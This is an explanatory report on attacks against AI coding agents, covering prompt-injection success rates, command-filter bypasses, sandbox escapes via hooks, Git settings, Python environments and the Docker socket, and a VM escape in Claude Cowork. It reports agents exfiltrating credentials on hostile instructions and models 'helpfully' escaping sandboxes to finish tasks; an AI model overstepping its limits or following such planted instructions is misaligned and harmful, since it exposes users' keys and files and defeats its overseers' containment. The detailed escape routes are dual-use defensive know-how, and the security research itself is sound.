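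A repository can turn off the approval step. Aider accepts settings from a file inside the project, and a malicious project can use that file to turn on automatic testing and choose the test command. Aider then runs the command after the user accepts the first edit. Attackers don't need a settings file like this on automated test servers, where approving everything is the default, as Adversa's Ben Simon told SecurityWeek.

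The survey covered neither Claude Code nor Codex. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, built an attack on both that began when a user asked the agent to check a third-party library for security flaws. The attack ran unauthorised code in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and in Codex with GPT-5.5. Security reviews are particularly awkward for agents because they involve reading code that isn't yet known to be safe.

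### How often models obey hostile text

AI companies publish figures for how often hostile text steers their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test developed with the testing firm Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and other AI developers. Participants in a competition attacked leading models in 28 scenarios, which covered coding, operating a graphical interface and using other tools. The test uses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. The results below give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

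| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The rate for a single attempt was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without the extra safeguards it uses in products, while the competitors' public services may have included some. The attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody could revise one that failed. The company warns that a model can do well on a fixed set and still be vulnerable to new attacks. The set mixes coding with other work, so 2.0% is not a rate for coding agents alone.

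VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The figures come from Anthropic's system card for the model, which includes tests with adaptive attackers, who can change their approach after a failure. The AI Now attack worked on the later Opus 4.8, so a score of zero in one coding environment is weak evidence about real projects.

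Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it reports. It also says the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

The number of attempts changes these rates a great deal, though less than one might expect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an older Gray Swan result in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed with probability

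$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{100} \approx 99\%.$$

The actual figure is much lower, probably because some situations are easy to attack and nearly every attack fails in others. A user whose work resembles the easy situations faces a higher risk than the average.

Even a large set of attacks may contain few distinct ideas. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model to resist attacks found by two automated tools, one of which supplied 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger set in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller set. The researchers think the first tool had mostly reworded a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the team had picked them because simple attacks already worked on them,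 but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

The researchers then built a defence that rewarded variety. Ready-made attacks against it succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a public set of everyday tasks. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The tasks differ, so persistence alone doesn't explain the gap. The models were also small and doing general tasks, so the percentages are a poor guide to Claude Code or Codex.

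Security instructions in the prompt can help to some extent. IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) describes a study by Mithil Roshan and Shashank Nagesh, who attacked a coding agent before and after strengthening its security instructions. The success rate of single-message attacks fell from 19.48% to 2.60%, but the rate for attacks spread over several exchanges fell only from 75% to 46.88%.

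Other agents can also apply this kind of pressure. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports on 181 trials with coding agents running nine recent models. Each agent could get help with a bug from a forum of 24 other agents, which demanded that it first run an untrusted installation script. The coding agents ran the script in 24% of the trials, but never in a comparison that used an ordinary forum.

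An attacker can put one hostile file where thousands of agents will open it. If an agent had a 0.2% chance of obeying the file each time, which is the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, the attack would succeed about 20 times in 10,000 openings. That rate is too high if the model is the only thing keeping a stranger from a company's credentials, though it may be impressive for a language model.

### Repairing the command path

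Harness developers can make the filter parse commands the way the shell does, as in Continue's design. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could rebuild that design in two days, and recommends running its test commands before every release. But the filter has to match the shell that will run the command, and the survey did not test PowerShell on Windows or the special features of zsh, the usual shell on Macs. Some harnesses instead use a second model to judge the command, and the survey did not test this approach either.

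Another repair is to avoid the shell. The harness can give the operating system a program name and a list of arguments, and the program receives each argument exactly as written. If the model supplied `hel"lo"` this way, `echo` would print the quotation marks too. The filter would then check the same text that the program receives. The agent would lose variables, nested commands and the ability to connect programs in one line, so the harness would have to provide other ways to do that work.

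Passing arguments as a list doesn't prevent argument injection, because a program can still parse data as an option. Trail of Bits recommends that handlers put the separator `--` before any text from the model. Programs that support the separator treat everything after it as data. This would have stopped the attack through the search term, but it wouldn't help if the harness lets the model choose options freely.

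Developers can also confine the process in a sandbox instead of relying on the filter. Trail of Bits ranks sandboxing first and calls an allowlist without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed". Adversa AI prefers a filter like Continue's for an agent that works on a programmer's real files, because a container that holds the real project and keys leaves little outside it to protect. It also points out that users often turn containers off.

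The disagreement is mostly about what is inside the sandbox. If the agent can run tests without access to keys or the network, the sandbox protects the keys even when both the model and the filter fail. The project is still exposed, and a filter that requires approval for destructive commands can help protect it. But the filter can't be the main protection, because so many ordinary programs can start other programs or take instructions from a file.

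For users who can't wait for either repair, Adversa AI suggests keeping agents away from changes proposed by strangers and treating a project's settings files as untrusted code. It also recommends starting the agent with `$HOME` pointing to an empty folder, so programs don't find the user's keys in the usual place. The company ranks this the strongest temporary measure because it is always on and no single documented option turns it off. However, the keys are still on the disk and the account's permissions haven't changed, so any command that gives the keys' full path can open them.

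## Sandboxed agents that write files for programs outside the sandbox

A sandbox should protect the machine even after the model has followed hostile instructions and the command filter has allowed the resulting command. In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published seven ways around the protections of four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report that the agent usually wrote something it was allowed to write, which a program outside the sandbox later ran or trusted, and that the agent almost never had to break out of the sandbox itself.

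### How a local sandbox works

A local sandbox shares the user's kernel. When the harness starts a command, it gives the kernel a set of restrictions for that process, and the kernel applies them in addition to its usual permission checks for the user's account.

macOS sandboxes processes with Seatbelt, an Apple engine that applies a list of rules called a profile. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* that a profile can take permissions away from a process but can't add any. Apple deprecated the command for applying profiles years ago, but nearly all coding agents on Macs still depend on it.

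On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a small program that runs a command in a restricted environment built from namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of one part of the system, such as the folders or network connections. Bubblewrap can make the project folder writable and the rest of the disk read-only, or leave a folder out so that the command can't find it.

Linux sandboxes often also use seccomp and Landlock. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It can block a whole kind of request, but it can't look up which file a request names. Landlock lets a process permanently give up access to files outside certain folders.

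Child processes inherit these restrictions, so the restrictions also cover whatever `npm test` starts. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's red team, gives this as the reason to enforce them with the operating system instead of checks in the harness.

Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the network only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the proxy checks each requested domain against a list of approved domains and asks the user about new ones. It doesn't decrypt the traffic and relies on the domain name the program supplies, so a program may be able to disguise its real destination. Anthropic also warns that approving a site as broad as GitHub can give an attacker somewhere to send stolen data.

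The file and network limits depend on each other. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only in the working folder but can read almost the whole disk, which may include the keys that log the programmer in to other machines. The network limit keeps the agent from sending those keys out. Without the file limit, the agent could change a file that another program runs and get onto the network through that program.

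### What is on by default

Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on. They can then let sandboxed commands run without approval or continue to approve each one. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, unless the user has changed a setting to prevent this. If a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, the model can retry it outside the sandbox, but only if the user approves.

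According to Lisichkin's *One Docker socket to rule them all* (2026), the AI code editor Cursor runs commands automatically in a sandbox by default, and the user has to turn on network access separately. Codex CLI also runs commands in a sandbox and keeps the network off unless the user turns it on.

Anthropic promotes sandboxing partly as a way to interrupt users less. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal usage. It doesn't say how many people took part, what work they did or how the prompts were counted. A large drop is plausible, since commands that stay within the sandbox's limits no longer need approval. But the figure measures only interruptions, and doesn't show what the commands that ran without approval did.

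Anthropic also claims that the sandbox keeps even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". Pillar's results for similar sandboxes are a good reason to doubt that claim, though Pillar published no finding about Claude Code.

### A hook in the project folder

The clearest example is a Cursor flaw involving hook settings, which can start a script at the end of the model's turn. Cursor accepted these settings in Claude Code's format and read them from a file inside the project. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that the agent could write this file itself.

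Suppose the agent reads a setup guide containing hostile instructions and adds a hook to the settings file. The kernel allows the write because the sandboxed process is writing inside the workspace. When the model finishes its turn, Cursor's hook engine, which runs outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions, reads the file and starts the hook's command. The new process has no sandbox rules attached to it, so the kernel allows it to do whatever the user could do.

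Cohen's test only opened the calculator, but the command could have copied the user's keys instead. No approval prompt appeared, because the agent never requested to run the command.

Both times, the kernel correctly applied its rule for the agent's process, but the hook engine carried out the harmful command. The hook engine was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A process's restrictions pass to its children, but the hook engine was not a child of the agent's shell. Restrictions don't normally pass to the files a process writes either, so the hook engine could not detect that this hook came from inside the sandbox.

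Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0. *CVE-2026-48124*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the flaw as running hook commands "without dedicated user approval". Cohen suggests that an approval prompt should name both the command and the file it came from. His stronger fix is to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands, which would still protect a user who approves the prompt without reading it.

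This could also go wrong without an attacker. An agent asked to format the code after every turn might reasonably write a hook to do it, and any mistake in that hook would then take effect outside the sandbox.

### Other programs that run project files

Editors contain many programs that act on project files, such as the Python extension that comes with Cursor. When the user opens a project, the extension looks for virtual environments, which are folders that hold a project's own Python setup, and runs the Python program in each one to check its version. Lisichkin showed in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (2026) that the sandbox allowed the agent to replace that program, and that the extension then ran the replacement outside the sandbox.

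The extension recognises a virtual environment by the files in it, whatever the folder is called, so blocking writes to folders with the usual names would not have helped. Lisichkin got it to run his test program from folders named `data_cache` and `build_output`. He recommends turning off the automatic search or preventing the agent from creating the files that make up an environment. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* lists Cursor versions before 3.1.2 as vulnerable.

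Git settings caused a similar problem in Cursor. These settings can name helper programs for Git to run. Git usually keeps the settings in a folder called `.git`, but a project can give the folder another name. Cursor's sandbox rules matched paths, so they missed a renamed folder, and the editor's Git extension ran the helper named in that folder's settings.

Antigravity is built on VS Code, an editor in which a project can define tasks that run when someone opens its folder. Google had blocked the agent from writing to several sensitive files in the project's settings folder, but not to the one that defines tasks. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, used that file to run a command on the host the next time the user opened the project, even if the agent's session had ended long before.

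Google could add the missing file to its list of files the agent may not write. Lisichkin objects that this list already failed because somebody forgot an entry. He would prefer a list of files the agent may write, but he doesn't think this solves the problem either, because it still restricts only the agent. He thinks the editor should stop automatically running settings that an agent has written.

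Codex CLI had a related flaw in 2025. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that it treated commands in a project's configuration as trusted. This trust depended on the file's location rather than its contents, so an attacker could later replace a harmless entry with a malicious one without a new approval.

### Commands and services that escape the rules

Three of Pillar's findings had a different cause. Codex CLI had a built-in list of safe commands that ran without approval and outside the sandbox. One was `git show`, which normally displays information about a saved version of a project. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) found that a `git show` option could write text to a file, including the project's Git settings. The user's next ordinary Git command could then start a program the attacker had chosen.

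Trail of Bits had seen the same weakness in allowlists. It was more harmful here because Codex used the list to decide which commands needed the sandbox, so the command ran without the restrictions that would have blocked the write.

Pillar reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd's reviewers couldn't reproduce it at first because the model refused the hostile instruction. Fogel argues that the refusal was irrelevant, since the model might comply on another attempt and nothing else would stop the command. OpenAI released a fix about four weeks after the report. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the security company Mend.io's vulnerability database, Codex now inspects the arguments of Git commands and requires approval for any command that does more than read. In the developer's guide *Codex CLI Command Safety*, Vaughan (2026)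 reports that later hardening also blocks Git helpers supplied by a project.

Fogel also recalls an earlier escape from Codex's sandbox, in September 2025. The harness had set where the sandbox allowed writes based on a working folder that the model chose, so the model could in effect control where it was allowed to write.

In the Docker finding, Lisichkin reached the user's home folder from inside the sandboxes of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Docker Desktop runs containers on a Mac through a daemon, a background service with access to the user's files. Other programs send it requests through a socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. The sandboxes limited file writes to the workspace and temporary folders, but with network access on, an agent could send the daemon a request to open the home folder.

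Here too the kernel enforced the agent's limits but let the daemon act for the agent. Anthropic warns of the same danger in Claude Code, where permission to use Docker's socket "would effectively grant access to the host system". Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running Docker commands outside it.

Antigravity's Seatbelt profile failed in a more traditional way. Google wrote it to allow everything by default and deny particular dangers, rather than deny everything by default and allow what the agent needed. macOS normally blocks the launch of any program that a sandboxed process has created, and Apple strengthened this check in 2023 after a researcher got around it. Google's profile still allowed operations that defeated the stronger check, so the agent could start a program outside the sandbox.

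This attack worked only when Antigravity's Secure Mode was off, its terminal sandbox was on, and commands were set to run without approval. Secure Mode is on by default, but people who turn on a sandbox so they can stop approving commands might well choose these settings.

### How the vendors responded

Cohen and colleagues sort the seven findings into four failure modes.

| Failure mode | Product and cause | Response |
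|---|---|---|
| The sandbox allows everything it doesn't list | Antigravity: Seatbelt profile | Google lowered the severity and didn't patch it |
| Project files can run code | Cursor: hook settings | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| | Cursor: Python environment | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| | Cursor: Git settings under another name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| | Antigravity: task settings | Google lowered the severity and didn't patch it |
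| The harness judges commands by name | Codex CLI: `git show` | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| A service outside the sandbox acts for the agent | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI: Docker | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI and Google did not accept it as a vulnerability |

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google left both Antigravity flaws unpatched. Cohen and colleagues list a fix for the Docker problem without saying who made it, but Lisichkin describes a fix only from Cursor, which rated the flaw as high severity. OpenAI agreed that Codex was not meant to behave this way and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because the user has to allow access to the socket. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

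Google lowered the severity of the Antigravity flaws on the grounds that they are hard to exploit, since an attacker needs the user to trust a project containing hostile text or fall for some other deception. This is partly fair, because most of Pillar's demonstrations gave the agent its instructions directly, so they show what happens when the model complies but not how often a hidden instruction would succeed. But programmers open strangers' projects every day, and the sandbox is meant to contain the agent when the model does comply.

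Pillar also sells a product that monitors what programs do with files an agent has written, so it has a reason to stress this danger. The vendors' patches are better evidence than Pillar's conclusions about the industry.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory for agents that run commands:

- The sandbox should allow network connections only to approved destinations. This makes it harder to send out stolen data or give an attacker remote control of the machine.
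- The operating system should block writes outside the workspace. Otherwise an agent could change files that run automatically, such as the shell's startup file.
- The agent should never write to configuration files for agents or their extensions, even inside the workspace. The user has to edit these by hand, and clicking "approve" is not enough.

The second control wouldn't have prevented any of the four flaws in which project files ran code, because the agent wrote inside the workspace. The third control, which is meant for this case, would have stopped the hook in Cursor, the task in Antigravity and arguably the Git settings if the vendors had listed the right files. But the program inside a Python environment isn't a configuration file, and Lisichkin's folders with ordinary names show how hard it would be to list such programs. The network control wouldn't have stopped a replacement for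 that program from running either, and if it covered only the agent's processes, the replacement could have connected to anything.

For `git show`, the second and third controls would have worked if they had applied to every command. NVIDIA argues that operating-system limits should make lists of safe commands redundant. The Codex flaw supports this, because the list was harmful in exempting commands from the stronger protection.

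Of the three controls, only the network control addresses the Docker problem. Blocking the agent's writes outside the workspace doesn't help when Docker's daemon does the writing. On a Mac, connecting to Docker's socket counts as a network operation, so a sandbox with the network off can block it. Network rules have to cover services on the same machine as well as websites, but a developer might think of them as a list of websites and forget the local services.

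Antigravity's Seatbelt profile was an attempt at the second control, but it failed because of how Google wrote it. NVIDIA recommends denying by default any action that no rule covers, and Lisichkin proposes the same. Network limits on the agent's process would not have applied to a program that had started outside the sandbox.

There is some evidence that the network control slows real attackers. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of red-team attacks on several agents, most of them connected to chat services. The testers could often open a direct connection to the agent's machine when it had no strict network limits. Strict limits forced them to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable, but they still obtained secrets by persuading agents to reveal them in the chat.

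The same tests confirmed that an agent without a command tool can run code by writing a file that another process executes. NVIDIA now recommends limiting agents to a workspace whose files are never executed. This might suit an agent that writes reports, but it would prevent a coding agent from doing its job, which requires writing programs and running them.

### What the controls cost the developer

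Network limits interrupt work whenever a project needs something new from the internet, such as a package or its documentation. In Claude Code, a user can approve a domain once and allow it from then on. NVIDIA wants a new approval each time an action would otherwise break the sandbox's rules, because an attacker could later exploit an old one. Asking every time would bring back many of the prompts that Anthropic's sandbox was supposed to remove. Approving a short list of sites in advance avoids some of these prompts, but somebody has to maintain the list.

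Restricting writes to certain folders breaks tools that keep files elsewhere. Anthropic mentions `npm` and two programs for managing servers, `kubectl` and `terraform`, as tools that may need extra folders. It recommends allowing writes to just those folders rather than running the whole tool outside the sandbox. A profile that denies by default also takes harness developers longer to write. Lisichkin warns that they may spend a week tracking down unexplained failures because they forgot to allow some service.

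The ban on configuration files prevents the agent from adding a hook, connecting an external tool or updating its own standing instructions. A programmer might well want to delegate these small jobs, but under NVIDIA's rule has to do them by hand. Extending the ban to Python environments, as Lisichkin suggests for Cursor, would be more inconvenient, because creating an environment is often the first step in setting up a Python project.

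Another option is to put the whole editor inside the sandbox, along with its extensions, hooks and Git integration. NVIDIA recommends this but doesn't make it mandatory. Pillar's findings suggest that it should be mandatory, because no other measure on NVIDIA's list would have covered the Python extension without someone having to predict which files the extension would run. The editor would lose easy access to keys and services outside the sandbox, unless the user let some of them in and weakened the boundary again. Running the editor in a virtual machine could also give it a separate kernel. Neither arrangement protects a colleague who copies the finished project to another computer and opens it in an unsandboxed editor, because the hook or task is copied with the other files.

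## A virtual machine that could reach the whole host disk

Claude Cowork on the Mac ran its agent's commands in a virtual machine with a separate kernel. On July 23, 2026, Accomplish AI, which also makes a desktop agent, published a way to escape that virtual machine. Its researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent one short message. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI told The Hacker News that the agent then read and wrote files across the Mac without a permission prompt. The company called the flaw SharedRoot; root is the administrator account on Unix systems.

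### How a virtual machine separates guest from host

A bug in the user's kernel can undo a local sandbox, because the sandboxed process runs on that kernel. A virtual machine, called the guest, runs the process on its own kernel instead. A program on the user's computer, the host, gives the guest some memory, processor time and imitation hardware, which the guest's kernel manages as if they were a whole computer. This program is called a hypervisor. The guest's disk is a large file on the host. Pluto Security examined Cowork's files and found a 10-gigabyte disk image containing Ubuntu, a common version of Linux.

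An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel controls everything in the guest. To reach the host, the attacker normally needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the emulated hardware, and such flaws are much rarer.

But an agent in a completely sealed guest can't work on the user's files, so the host has to share some of them. Cowork does this through VirtioFS, where the guest sends each file request to a process on the host, which opens the real file. These requests don't break the hypervisor's isolation, because the host is set up to answer them. The folders the host shares therefore determine how much of the host the guest can reach.

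### The intended design

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork because most office workers, unlike programmers, can't read the command in a permission prompt. *How we contain Claude across products*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. For Cowork, the company wanted a boundary that was "absolute and always-on". Felix, who works on Cowork at Anthropic, wrote in a forum comment that two of the reasons were that Claude gets a computer to program that is separate from the user's, and that the virtual machine offers "hard guarantees at the boundary".

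Inside the guest, each session runs under its own temporary user account with no administrator rights, and a seccomp filter further restricts its programs. A background service called `coworkd`, which runs as root, gives the session access to the folders the user has connected. Passwords and keys stay in the Mac's keychain, outside the guest.

Anthropic says that Cowork can attach a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The third mode might have saved the Davidovs' photographs, although an agent could presumably still overwrite files in it.

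According to the same post, the guest mounts the user's chosen folder and Claude's settings folder, and "nothing else on the host is visible". Willison had inferred something similar when Cowork launched. In a blog entry named after Anthropic's post, *How we contain Claude across products*, Willison (2026) praised the company for its detail, because it is hard to know how far to trust a sandbox without good documentation.

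### One mount for the whole disk

The host shared its entire file system with the guest and allowed writing. Only the guest's root user could see this mount. `coworkd` presented only the connected folders to the session's user, so an agent working normally saw what Anthropic had described.

A permission check in the guest's kernel therefore enforced the rule "only the connected folders". Any bug that let an ordinary process become root in the guest would let it bypass that check. Accomplish AI used CVE-2026-46331, or pedit COW, a memory-handling fault in the part of the Linux kernel that controls network traffic. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) reports severity scores of 7.8 out of 10 from the Linux kernel's maintainers and 6.7 from Ubuntu.

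Once the agent was root, its file requests reached the host through the usual channel. The process that answered them ran as the logged-in Mac user, so macOS let it open any file that user could open, including SSH keys (which log the user in to other machines) and passwords for cloud services. The hypervisor and the host's permission checks kept working throughout. Without the guest's check, however, the agent had the user's ambient authority, just as it would have had with no virtual machine.

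The published reports don't make clear why Anthropic shared the whole disk. Convenience is a plausible reason, since a service in the guest can attach a newly connected folder at once if the disk is already shared. Antipov (2026), in *Дайте ИИ одну папку, и он заберёт весь ваш компьютер*, notes that the mount was protected only by the need for administrator rights in the guest. That protection is weak by Anderson's standard because the Linux kernel is so large.

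### Limits inside the guest and outside it

According to Anthropic's post, Cowork's virtual machine has six isolation mechanisms. The host enforces two, which would still hold if an agent became root in the guest. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic kept "deliberately minimal because the outer layers carry the rest".

This is a reasonable way to divide the work, provided the outer layers enforce the important limits. Two months later, SharedRoot showed that the limit on folders depended on the guest. The host only let the guest reach files through the shared mount, but this gave little protection because the mount covered the host's disk.

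Accomplish AI mainly recommends sharing only the connected folders with the virtual machine. An agent that became root could then damage those folders and the guest itself, but could not reach other files on the host. The company's second choice is to mount the host disk read-only, which would protect the user's files from changes but still let the agent read the keys.

Its other suggestions make it harder to become root. They include tightening the system-call filter, stopping ordinary users from creating user namespaces (isolated environments in Linux), and preventing the kernel from automatically loading unused components. These are worth having, but the disk would still depend on the same single check. Yomtov argues that the part of Linux with this bug regularly produces similar ones, and that a product which relies on patching them is "structurally one bug behind". He has an interest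 in making the problem sound permanent, but the history of Linux supports his claim. SOCRadar also considers the broad mount the most consequential part of the design.

The security company Armadin had already become root in Cowork's guest on Windows without a kernel bug. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that a service on the host passed certain requests to the guest without checking them. Anthropic rejected Armadin's report because the attacker must already be running code on the host. The objection is fair, since such an attacker could probably open the user's files anyway, but the finding is another reason to assume that an attacker might become root in the guest. According to SOCRadar, nobody has established whether SharedRoot works on Windows.

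The virtual machine also doesn't confine everything Cowork does. At first, the whole agent, including the harness, ran in the guest. Anthropic later moved the harness to the host because Cowork became unusable whenever the guest failed to start. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that in a local session, the harness reads and writes files in connected folders directly on the device, and an ordinary permission system in the application limits it to those folders. Shell commands and code written by Claude still run in the guest. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code. That reasoning doesn't extend to the file tools, which now rely on the application's permission system.

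### Anthropic's three boundaries

Cowork is one of three designs that Anthropic compares in its post. The table gives each as the company intended it.

| Product | Where commands run | Main boundary | What a compromised agent could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | A temporary container using gVisor | The session's container |
| Claude Code | The user's machine | The user's approval, plus Seatbelt or bubblewrap | The workspace |
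| Cowork, in a local session | A Linux guest on the user's machine | The hypervisor | The connected folders |

gVisor is a Google program that handles a container's system calls itself, so the container has little direct contact with the real kernel. It suits claude.ai because the chat service doesn't need the user's disk.

Anthropic also describes a failure in Claude Code, which used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A hook in a stranger's project could therefore run before the user agreed. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read those settings only after the user answers.

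In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, there was little to mark it as an attack, and Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft. The credentials were in a file in the home folder, the kind of file that SharedRoot made accessible to Cowork.

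Cowork's own published failure involved the network. The guest could contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's API. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits the security company Prompt Armor with finding that a hostile document could get Claude to upload the user's files through that API to an attacker's account. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the session's own token, and placed it inside the guest because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests. A process with root access to the guest could presumably interfere with that proxy as well.

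Anthropic concludes from these cases that widely used components such as hypervisors held, while the parts it built around them failed. SharedRoot only partly fits this conclusion. The hypervisor held and Anthropic's mount setup was at fault, but the Linux kernel, which is among the most widely used software, also failed.

### Patched or only mitigated

Accomplish AI estimated that SharedRoot exposed about 500,000 Mac users who ran Cowork locally. This is not a count of people whose files were stolen, and the press reports that repeat the number give no method for it. SOCRadar found no confirmed attacks, and the evidence that the escape works is a test on the researchers' own Mac.

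Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a label for findings that a company doesn't treat as a vulnerability in its product. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so because the escape depended on a flaw in Linux, not in Cowork, and applying the Linux fix would solve it.

The Linux maintainers' fix would stop this escape, but it leaves the user's whole disk in the guest, and the maintainers didn't decide to put it there. Anthropic wrote in its own post that the design should limit a compromised Claude to the workspace folder, but the design failed to do that as soon as the guest's kernel failed. Accomplish AI has a commercial reason to emphasize this weakness, since SourceForge describes its product as an agent that automates everyday tasks on the user's own machine. But the description of the mount doesn't depend on that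 interest, and Anthropic didn't dispute it in its reported reply.

Reports disagree about whether Anthropic fixed the flaw. The Hacker News wrote that users were affected before Anthropic patched it, but also that Anthropic closed the report "without issuing a fix". 9to5Mac repeated the first claim. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an AI-incident database entry with an AI-written summary, says Anthropic addressed the issue. Both Antipov and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* report that there was no direct fix and that people who ran Cowork locally remained exposed.

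Anthropic had mitigated SharedRoot but not patched it when these reports appeared. The supposed patch changed a default, so that new versions of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud, where the escape doesn't work, unless the user chose otherwise. None of the reports describes a narrower mount or names a corrected version. By contrast, Rapid7 lists a different fault in Cowork's virtual machine, a failure to check the disk image for tampering, with its own CVE number and advice to upgrade past version 1.2278.0.

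Anthropic presents cloud sessions mainly as a convenience, because Claude can keep working after the user closes the laptop. These sessions also make the folder check safer by running it on a different machine from the agent's code. The code runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. If the agent needs a local file, it sends a request to the Claude app on the user's computer, which checks the request and opens only files in connected folders. An agent that became root in the sandbox would still have to get past that check. The drawbacks are that any local file the agent opens goes to Anthropic's servers for processing, and the agent can't reach the computer when the app is offline.

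Local sessions are now rarer. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks started on the device before October 6, 2026 still run locally, though existing company installations can continue to run sessions locally. According to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, agents also work on local folders with a sandbox virtual machine in organisations that run Claude Desktop through a third-party provider. SOCRadar recommends that anyone still running Cowork locally check which kernel the guest runs, because the Claude app's version number isn't enough to tell.

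### What the model contributed

Any program running under the session's account could have used the same kernel bug and found the same mount, even without a language model. For instance, if the agent had installed a malicious package to convert some documents, the package could have escaped without the model proposing any harmful command.

In Accomplish AI's demonstration, the model ran the commands, but the press accounts don't report what the short message asked for. Claude did little more than follow instructions if the message told it to run a program the researchers had prepared, but the result is much more informative about the model if Claude was given a goal and had to find the way out itself. A working exploit for the kernel bug was already public, so the demonstration isn't good evidence that Claude can discover such an escape unaided.

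Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and that more capable models are better at finding routes nobody thought to block. An agent with no hostile instructions might therefore try to get around a folder limit because it needs a file outside that folder.

Outsiders can also get code into the guest by prompt-injecting the model. SOCRadar names this as a possible starting point for the attack but found no evidence that the attack requires it.

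An ordinary program run directly on the Mac could usually have read the user's SSH keys without exploiting any flaw. Anthropic built the virtual machine so that a user wouldn't have to judge each program Claude writes.

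## API keys an agent can use without seeing them

The SSH keys and cloud passwords that SharedRoot exposed were on the Mac's disk because ordinary programs look for them there. An agent needs credentials too. Every request to its model's provider includes an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to charge, and the agent may need a similar token to publish code on GitHub. Anyone who copies such a string can use it from another computer.

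### Keys within the agent's reach

Programmers tend to keep API keys in configuration files or in environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the programs it starts. If a programmer sets `GITHUB_TOKEN` in a terminal and then starts an agent there, the agent receives the token, and so do the package manager and test runner it launches. *Your coding agent has your keys*, an essay on local agents, points out that many developers set these variables in the shell's startup file, so every new terminal has them. A process running under the same account can also read keys stored in files.

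An agent can also leak a key without an attacker. Suppose a user asks for code that calls a payment service, and the agent opens `.env`, a file where many projects keep their settings, to find the key's name. The agent doesn't need the key's value, but the value is on the same line, so it enters the model's context and the harness sends it to the model's provider with the rest of the prompt. @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*, a Japanese account of an analysis Docker published in July 2026, describes how such a key can end up in generated configuration files, test code and commits.

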